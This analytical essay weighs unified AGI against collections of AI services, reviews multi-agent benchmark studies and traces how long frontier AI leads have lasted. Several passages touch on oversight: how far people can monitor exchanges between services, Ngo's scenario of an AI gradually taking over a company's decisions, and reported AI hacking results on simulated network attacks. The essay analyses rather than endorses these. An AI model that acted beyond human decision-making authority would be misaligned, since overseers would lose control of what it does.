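The other main argument for unified systems comes from the history of machine learning. In end-to-end training, developers train a whole system on its final result instead of designing and training each part separately. Shah pointed out that this approach had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He therefore expected a single AGI to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, once somebody could build one.

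Drexler doubts that end-to-end training could extend to everything at once. Driving, conversation and AI research have different inputs and outputs and different standards of success, so it isn't clear what the final result would be. Separate parts can also learn from a wider range of situations. Children rarely chase balls into roads, so a system trained only on driving might handle this badly. But children often chase balls in playgrounds, and a separate system that had learned about them there could help the car.

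Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and during training they came to specialise in different features of language. He takes this as evidence that dividing the work is efficient even in a task that looks indivisible. The example supports Ngo's view just as well, because nobody assigned the networks these roles and the result was one system.

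Between these positions, services could remain separate but train together. A translator and a spelling corrector might share a language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah accepted that such designs form a spectrum, but warned that closer integration would make it harder for people to understand what passed between the services. That would remove some of the safety Drexler hoped to gain.

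In correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that fields such as ancient Greek, particle physics and traffic planning have few direct connections, no matter who studies them. Shah suspected that they look separate only because human minds are limited. He agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but he thought an integrated system would do better on any particular task it had trained for, given enough data, computing power and model size. Harder tasks would need more of all three.

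Two years later he concluded from this that, at any given time, people would use structured collections for the most difficult tasks AI could do. As resources grew, unified systems would take over those tasks, and people would build new collections for still harder ones. He expected this to continue until AI was a little beyond human level. If he is right, the value of a unified system depends on the task and the date. It might be the best translator for years before it could match a collection of services at designing spacecraft.

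Ngo adds that even a successful collection of AI services might gradually turn into an agent. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep paying the executive and might let the AI make the decisions too, with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. But Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options. This argument is more convincing for a head of government than for a company whose competitors act faster by leaving people out of decisions.

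### How large would each service be?

Hanson treats this as a question about how far it is worth dividing up tasks. His argument against a sudden takeover by one AI concerned large jumps in innovation, but in *How Lumpy AI Services?* he points out that Drexler's argument concerns large lumps of work. Such a lump is a broad group of tasks that might be so inefficient to split among separate services that a single service ends up doing all of them.

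Drexler and his critics agree that people can observe and control what passes between services more easily than what happens inside one. If tasks can be divided into small pieces, most of the important exchanges will happen between services, where people can observe them. If tasks can only be divided into large pieces, a few services will each have a broad range of abilities, and people will have more reason to worry about what those services might do with the wrong goals.

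Hanson expects AI to be divided up a good deal. Even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of internal structure, and he thought broader systems would need much more. He thinks people often overestimate how easy it is to make large unstructured software work, just as they overestimate how easy it is to build enormous firms. He says technology firms are larger than efficiency alone would make them, because of patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulations, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. If large AI suppliers are dangerous, he says, governments should start by reducing these incentives to grow.

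The number of services would determine the number of suppliers only if each service were also a separate business. Drexler and Mark Miller proposed something like this in 1988. In their "agoric computing", small software modules would have their own resources and property rights and provide services to one another.

### General models in specialised jobs

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought its general picture of AI development still fitted well, although large language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined systems that each provided a specialised service, but one model could translate, summarise documents, answer medical questions and write code.

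He conceded that, in light of language models, general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought", and he now considered it likely that somebody would develop them. He also conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that packing every ability into one system would be too complex. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents.

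His reason was that a general model can take on a narrow role if developers train it further on one subject or give it instructions for the job. Writing instructions for an existing model is much quicker than training a new one, so a collection can respond to a new request almost as quickly as a single AGI, which helps his case. But services built on a general model no longer have to be narrow systems. Ngo had predicted that services with similar needs would merge, and their underlying models largely have.

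In 2026, the leading models are general-purpose agents, and Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research. Dai suggested that somebody could simply connect a planner to an executor and to the internet. That now looks nearly right, since developers build agents by giving a general model tools and letting it plan and act in a loop. The long delay that might have given the world time to prepare its defences has not happened. If an agent can lead a research project, long-term planning can't be as far out of reach as Shah suspected in 2019.

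Drexler was more accurate about how AI would improve. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) reported that America's leading AI companies had begun to automate large parts of their research. It predicted that each company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and that almost all of these workers would be AI systems. This is the distributed process Drexler described, in which no single AI rewrites itself, except that the workers are general agents instead of narrow tools. Most of them are still not AGI agents in his sense, because they take their tasks from people, and developers usually train a new model instead of letting the old one change itself as it works.

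Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than one independent agent. Drexler goes further in the essay for AI Prospects, saying that systems with many components have become dominant and organising their work central. His evidence is a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research, which is old for a claim about 2026. Even if the claim is right, it concerns the number of components, not the number of companies behind them.

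That difference matters more now than it did in 2019. A small firm could have built a narrow service with data about a single task, so a collection of such services might have had thousands of independent suppliers. If every service is a general model with different instructions, only organisations that can train a competitive general model can be independent suppliers. Pooled learning, which once favoured the company with the most cars, can now favour the company whose model learns from the widest range of work. A customer who hires an AI translator, an AI lawyer and an AI engineer from three firms may be using one developer's model for all of them, and could lose all three services if that developer withdrew access.

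## Do many AI agents match one strong model?

Tomašev and colleagues' "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that AGI may first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills. If they are right, several companies could reach AGI together before any one of them did alone, and the first single AGI would have to compete with a group of agents that could already do the same range of work.

In the financial analysis example, four agents together produce a report that none of them could produce alone. But the agents differ mostly in their tools. One general model with the search engine, the document reader and permission to run code could do the whole job. So the example shows that a group can be more general than its members, but not that it would beat a single general agent.

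Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to specialise because of their scaffolding, the instructions and control software that developers build around a model. Scaffolding for legal work makes an agent better at law and may make it worse at everything else. Shared communication protocols then let specialised agents find one another and pass on work. A patchwork AGI could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to distribute tasks among existing agents. People might not notice at first, because the usual tests cover one system at a time.

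Tomašev and colleagues give two economic reasons to expect many agents instead of one, scarcity and dispersed knowledge. The scarcity argument is that a frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialised model might still cost slightly less. They therefore expect progress to come largely from better routers, which are programs that send each job to a suitable agent. This is a good argument for having many models, but one company could sell all of them, at a range of prices, and run the router too.

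### Knowledge that the centre lacks

Dispersed knowledge is a stronger reason to expect separate control. This argument goes back to *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, in which the economist Hayek (1945) asked whether one authority or many separate people should plan an economy. His answer depended on which arrangement would make fuller use of what people know. A committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but a shipper knows which cargo vessel is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Much of it disappears when officials turn it into statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions that depend on such knowledge.

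The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without having to learn which happened. Some switch to other metals, whose prices rise in turn, so the adjustment spreads through the economy even though hardly anyone knows the original cause.

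A central AGI could know all of chemistry and still not know that a pump in a particular factory has started to vibrate. Greater intelligence wouldn't solve this problem, because the AGI lacks information about the pump.

However, AI may make that information easier to collect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can shift control towards the centre in two ways. First, it can make explicit the tacit knowledge that people use but could never write down or hand over. For example, a system that watched an experienced buyer for a year might learn to make the same purchases. Second, it increases the amount of information a head office can process, so reports from 10,000 shops need no longer overwhelm it. They expect central control to bring the largest gains where a firm's assets are worth more when used together. They predict larger firms, more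 concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, agrees that the possibility of AI centralising power deserves attention.

Their argument is about where decisions are made within firms and society, and larger firms could still buy AI from competing suppliers. For example, a supermarket chain might take all pricing decisions away from its shop managers and give them to a model running on its own computers. Control would move from the shops to head office, not to an AI company.

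Some knowledge will probably stay local even so. Knowledge that people have reasons to withhold is harder to centralise than knowledge that only has to be used quickly. A sensor can report the vibrating pump in under a second, but a builder won't tell a rival's AI the lowest price they would accept for a job, and a hospital may not be allowed to send its patients' records elsewhere. Hayek noted that local knowledge is useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates. People's preferences are also partly local, because someone may not know how much extra they would pay for a quieter flat until they have seen two flats. An AI can guess from what similar people chose, but it still has to ask the person.

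### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Researchers can directly test the separate question of whether a team of agents works better than a single agent when both have the same information. The main difficulty is making the comparison fair. A team of four usually makes more calls to the underlying model than one agent, so it may do better only because it uses more computation. Careful experiments therefore limit both sides to similar amounts of computation, often measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

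In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept the instructions and tools the same. Trials had an average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. "Centralised" teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" teams, the agents debated with each other. "Hybrid" teams had an orchestrator, but the agents could also message each other directly.

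| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | About 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | About 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | About 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% |

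The figures are average success rates. Across all tasks and team structures, the average effect of using a team was close to zero, but teams raised the success rate by 28 percentage points in finance and lowered it by 40 in Minecraft.

The agents' recorded actions explain much of this difference. In the financial task, a single agent worked through the sources one after another and didn't cover enough of them. A centralised team split the task into three parts that hardly depended on one another. One agent studied news and regulation, another studied company filings, and a third studied the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

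In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting needed to be a separate task, and the messages between the agents used tokens that could have gone towards the task itself. Across all the experiments, centralised teams took about 28 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns.

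They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work the agents' coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0%, and centralised teams 53.7%. An orchestrator caught some kinds of mistake, such as forgetting a fact that an agent had established earlier, but on average this only offset the extra failures that came from working as a team.

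### Do stronger models need teams less?

Kim and colleagues found that teams help less as the single agent gets better, and that the benefit disappears once that agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. If it holds generally, teams will become less useful as models improve, at least on tasks of fixed difficulty.

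The exact threshold is doubtful. It comes from a regression with only six sets of tasks, and the interaction that produces it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the similarity of results within each set. The 16 combinations also used only 20 tasks each. Kim and colleagues offer the threshold as a guide to choosing a team structure.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers, using six small and mid-tier models. They compared a single agent with a team in which one agent talked to the customer, another read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. On average, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The rule predicted that the team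 would do better in two cases, but it did worse in both, by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on the team's tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and only by using 5.5 times as many tokens.

The team's design may explain much of this loss. The planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment with it. They also found that replacing the simulated customer turned one tie into a ten-point win for the team. Their results are a good reason not to assume that adding specialists helps, but they don't reliably show how much a well-built team would lose.

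### When does it pay to divide the work?

A single agent has one general advantage, which is that it can see everything. Suppose C is all the information it has about a problem, M is the summary that one member of a team passes to the next, and Y is the correct answer. If M was made only from C, it can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much one thing tells us about another. The result holds because anyone with C could write the summary and then answer from it. Tran and Kiela (2026) use this result in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* to argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same thinking budget, provided the single agent makes perfect use of its information.

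The test used questions that require several linked facts, and it covered three families of models and five kinds of team. The single agent scored best, or statistically tied with the best, at every thinking-token budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0% for a team that debated and 34.2% for a team that split each question into parts and worked on them in parallel.

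Real models don't make perfect use of their information. As an agent works, its context (the text it has to consider) fills up with earlier steps, and it tends to make more mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) weighs these mistakes against the drawbacks of handing the job to a fresh agent with a summary of the work so far. The fresh agent starts with an uncluttered context but may miss something the summary leaves out.

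Their example is an agent that has to check a ledger one transaction at a time. They suppose that the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in the context, the chance of completing a step correctly is e^(−g), where

g = 0.002 + 0.000005c

The agent's failure rate per step rises from about 1% at the first step to 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the hundredth. Suppose a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions, and each handover adds a 300-token summary and has a 2% chance of losing something essential. The table shows the chance of finishing the whole ledger without a mistake.

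| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% |

Anchan and Sen invented these figures to illustrate the model, but they also tested it on a ledger task. They measured how quickly a single agent's performance declined and how much a handover reduced it, and predicted that dividing the work would start to help at about ten transactions. Teams outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and didn't go below 20 transactions, so it didn't test where the advantage begins.

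This qualifies the lesson from Minecraft. A sequential task can suit a team if it is long and each agent needs to know only a little about what came before. For example, an agent that checks the next transaction may need only the current balance and a few reminders. In a three-step task, handing the work to another agent adds work and brings almost no benefit.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, studied how the amount that has to be handed over affects the result. They express a team's advantage at each handover as

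gain = H(M | m) − βΔ

M is the first agent's full context and m is the summary it passes on. H(M | m) is the information left out, which the next agent no longer has to search through, and Δ is the part of that information the next agent needed. β is larger for stronger models, which can cope with a cluttered context and use the details well. β wasn't measured directly, so the formula is better at explaining the results than predicting them.

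Yu and colleagues compared each team with a single agent that had to follow the same plan but could see the full history. The table gives the team's gain or loss in percentage points.

| Task | What the next agent needs | Qwen2.5-7B (weak) | GPT-4o-mini (medium) | Qwen3.5-27B (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Wide web searches | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
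| Online shopping | Prices and product details | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work | Exact earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans with strict limits | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

With the strong model, teams kept a small advantage on tasks where agents had little to hand over to each other, and lost badly where one agent's choices restricted everyone else's. Even the small advantage may depend on the comparison. In the household game, the shared plan had held the single agent back. An ordinary single agent that could make its own plan succeeded 90.3% of the time, slightly more than the team's 89.5%.

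### Teams that people design and teams that programs design

People who build a team by hand have to know the task well. Tomašev and colleagues are more interested in networks that organise themselves, but experiments with automatically designed teams have been disappointing so far. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six programs that create teams automatically with asking the same model each question five times and taking the most common answer. This vote usually did better than the teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro agents did better.

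The automatic teams were often less varied than they looked. In one program, the agents agreed immediately about 70% of the time when they ran on GPT-4o and over 90% on GPT-5. Of 14 team designs that another program produced, seven asked the model the same question three times and combined the answers. Paying for a team therefore often got a result very similar to taking a vote among one model's repeated answers.

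Jwalapuram and colleagues then made a task that should suit a team. Given a month of share prices for many companies and a list of several investors' trades, a system had to identify which investor could first reach a certain profit. The automatic teams still rarely beat the vote. A team that the researchers designed themselves raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5%, at a cost similar to the vote's. Its agents found the relevant prices and calculated each investor's result in parallel, and an ordinary program compared the results.

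The gain is very large, but the researchers had designed both the task and the team. Some of the improvement may also have come from the computer program, which a single agent could use too. The result does show that the right division of labour can improve performance a great deal. Like Drexler's service for building services, a patchwork AGI would need to find such a division for new tasks without an expert's help, which the six programs mostly couldn't do.

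### Can many cheap models replace an expensive one?

Most of the comparisons above use the same model on both sides. For the patchwork hypothesis, it matters just as much whether a team of weaker models can match one stronger model working alone.

In these experiments, good organisation sometimes made up for a small difference between models but never for a large one. In the household game, a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a single GPT-4o-mini and 90.3% for a single Qwen3.5-27B. In the shopping task, the Qwen2.5-7B team managed 22.3%, less than either of the stronger models alone. On the share-price problems, expert design raised the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 26.1% to 36.1%, still well short of the 57.0% that GPT-5 reached by voting. Expert design didn't help GPT-4o, which made too many errors in looking up prices and doing the calculations.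 Jwalapuram and colleagues also found that GPT-5 with a simple vote reliably beat the most sophisticated GPT-4o teams, using less than half as many tokens.

A router can save money even when its cheap models are weaker than the best one, because it can send them only the jobs they can do. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent a job and gets 80% right, while an expensive model costs 20 cents and gets 95% right, including every job the cheap one gets right. A perfect router would use the expensive model only for the 20% of jobs the cheap one would get wrong. It would get 95% right at an average cost of 4.8 cents, about a quarter of the price of using the expensive model every time. Sending a random 20% of jobs to the expensive model would cost the same but get only 83% right, so 12 of the 15 percentage points that the router gains over the cheap model come from picking the right jobs.

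When a computer can check answers at almost no cost, as when a program has to pass a set of tests, the router can send every job to the cheap model first and only the failures to the expensive one. This costs 5 cents a job and still gets 95% right. A legal opinion is harder to check, so the router has to estimate how difficult it will be before choosing a model.

Two of the automatic programs that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested had learned to choose a method for each question, and both chose badly. With GPT-5, one made a single plain call to the model for 74% of its steps on difficult web research, apparently because its training put too much weight on cost. The other chose expensive debates 85% of the time on science questions and 79% of the time on harder mathematics. These programs chose between ways of using a model, so they are only indirect evidence about routers that choose between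 models at different prices.

Kim and colleagues came closer to this by mixing strong and weak models in the same team for web research. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing made centralised teams worse. Across 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones scored an average of 12.6 points less than all-strong teams, while those that debated scored 2.0 points more. Strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, so a company that tries to save money by pairing a strong orchestrator with cheap workers risks worse results.

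Small specialised models might do better than small general ones, but most of the specialists in these experiments were general models with different instructions. In one of the automatic programs, agents told to act as experts in different subjects got 53.4% right, and agents all told to act as ordinary assistants got 54.4%. Telling a model to act as a chemist doesn't give it any more information about chemistry, but training it on a chemical company's own records might give it information that no general model has. Hayek's argument would apply to a model trained that way.

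Falling costs could also help the patchwork catch up with any fixed standard. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years. They expect the work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with many interchangeable suppliers. The best models would keep an advantage where the standard keeps rising, as it does between attackers and defenders in computer security.

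### Who controls the agents?

These results don't settle whether AI should come from one company or many, because most of the experiments used teams of copies of one model, all controlled by the researchers. Some of the gains don't require a team. In the ledger task, a single agent could summarize its progress, clear its context and carry on.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 6% of the time. But if the five are all right or all wrong together on half of the questions, the figure rises to 13%. Models from different companies may have fewer mistakes in common, which would be a benefit of separate suppliers. The size of that benefit depends on how similar their training was, and a single company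 could get some of it by training several different models.

Separate owners may also have different information. Tran and Kiela's argument for the single agent assumes that everything the team knows comes from information the single agent already has. Anchan and Sen point out that a related proof applies only if the team receives no new signals from outside. If a hospital's agent can read records that no other agent is allowed to see, a team that includes it may find an answer that a much more capable agent without them can't. The controlled experiments give both sides the same material, which makes them fair tests of teamwork but removes the main advantage Hayek saw in leaving decisions to separate people.

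Separate ownership also creates work and risks that these experiments exclude. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what agents on different people's devices would have to do before they could work together. An agent would announce a short description of its task, and others would judge whether they could help. They would then check each other's identities and reputations, and agree on who does what and how to share the benefits. A dishonest agent might cheat and return under a new name, or earn a good reputation in translation and exploit it in trading. Zhang and colleagues propose ways to prevent this, including separate reputations for different subjects, but have tested them only in simulations and a partial prototype.

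A company that owns all its agents can skip most of these steps because it already knows who they are and doesn't have to bargain with them. This could make central control cheaper for a job that uses only public information, even if the agents are no better. But the saving may not matter to the hospital if none of another company's agents can see its records.

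## How long have leads at the AI frontier lasted?

Among publicly released models, the leader has usually stayed ahead for a few weeks to a few months. The length of a lead matters because the marginal value of the leading AI system depends on how good its rivals are at the time. A system three months ahead gives its users three months of extra progress, while one three years ahead might do things that no rival can come close to doing.

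### Turning points into months

Epoch AI tracks general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A benchmark that distinguished the best models of 2023 from one another is too easy for those of 2026, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model to put old and new systems on the same scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

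The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A gap in points therefore converts into months of progress:

months = 12 × gap ÷ 14

Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about 4.3 months of progress. Within about a week, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two together at the top of the index. Converting a score gap into months measures how much progress separates two models, but not how long the leader will stay ahead, because a rival may already be testing its next model.

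The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress. New results can also change a score later. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared it with its rivals. It later gained three points, equivalent to two and a half months, or over half of Fable 5.2's apparent lead.

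### How long each leader stayed ahead

The table uses Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. For each model that set a record, it gives the number of days until another developer released a model with an equal or higher score.

| Record-setting model | Released | First match by another developer | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
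| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
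| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The median lead lasted about three and a half months. The longest, o3's seven months, is probably overstated, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 84 days, and a difference that small is not meaningful on this scale.

OpenAI set ten of the twelve records. It often beat its own best model before anyone else could, and it held first place continuously from December 2025 to June 2026. So although rivals reached each level of capability within months, the same company could stay in front for much longer. Throughout those six months, a customer who refused to use OpenAI would have had to accept a somewhat weaker model.

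### Open-weight and Chinese models

Distributed AI systems can reliably be at least as capable as the best open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than it. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. This method is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5% of statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), or nearly seven months by the formula above. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open-weight models were not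 catching up in early 2026.

They may have done so since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, puts the lag of the leading open models at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

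China's lag is similar, since its strongest models are often open-weight. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's September data was Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 157.3 points. Moonshot announced it in July 2026, 133 days after OpenAI passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag would be about seven months if Kimi K3's true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, and under three months if it were at the top. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

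### The answer depends on the test

A general score averages over skills with very different gaps. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Even within hacking, the gap depends on the type of exercise. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. On short tasks requiring one or two skills, it did as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a whole company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI had fewer networks than tasks. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed.

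The leaders also have different strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of high-value work such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering. The best model for a law firm may therefore not be the best one for a software company.

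Developers can choose tests on which their models do well. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Yet Epoch places K3 about four points below Sol and five below Fable. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones.

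A test can also become too easy to reveal a lead. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known software flaw and has it try to make the program crash. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, scored 84.5%, more than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which requires a working attack. Epoch regards CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning the best models score about as high as faults in the test allow. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so models from different years should not be compared on a single fixed set.

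Even a real lead on an index may make little difference to a particular job. Hong's team tested six models, including the top two on the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from commercial release because of its skill at hacking. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead launched Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in credits.

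AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the attack.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploiting software flaws rather than finding them, and compares Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was therefore closer to four months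 than seven, and the overlapping intervals mean it could have been much smaller. Some early comparisons found no lead because they used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

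The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, disputes that there was an unexpected jump and says the latest models' hacking skills follow a long-standing trend. The Forum may well be right about finding flaws, but Epoch's estimate is more convincing for exploitation, since even the low end of its interval puts Mythos Preview three months ahead.

Anthropic partly lifted the restriction itself on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had caught up on at least one important test by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Mythos Preview had made some of its biggest gains on that test. A public rival therefore took at most five months to match it there.

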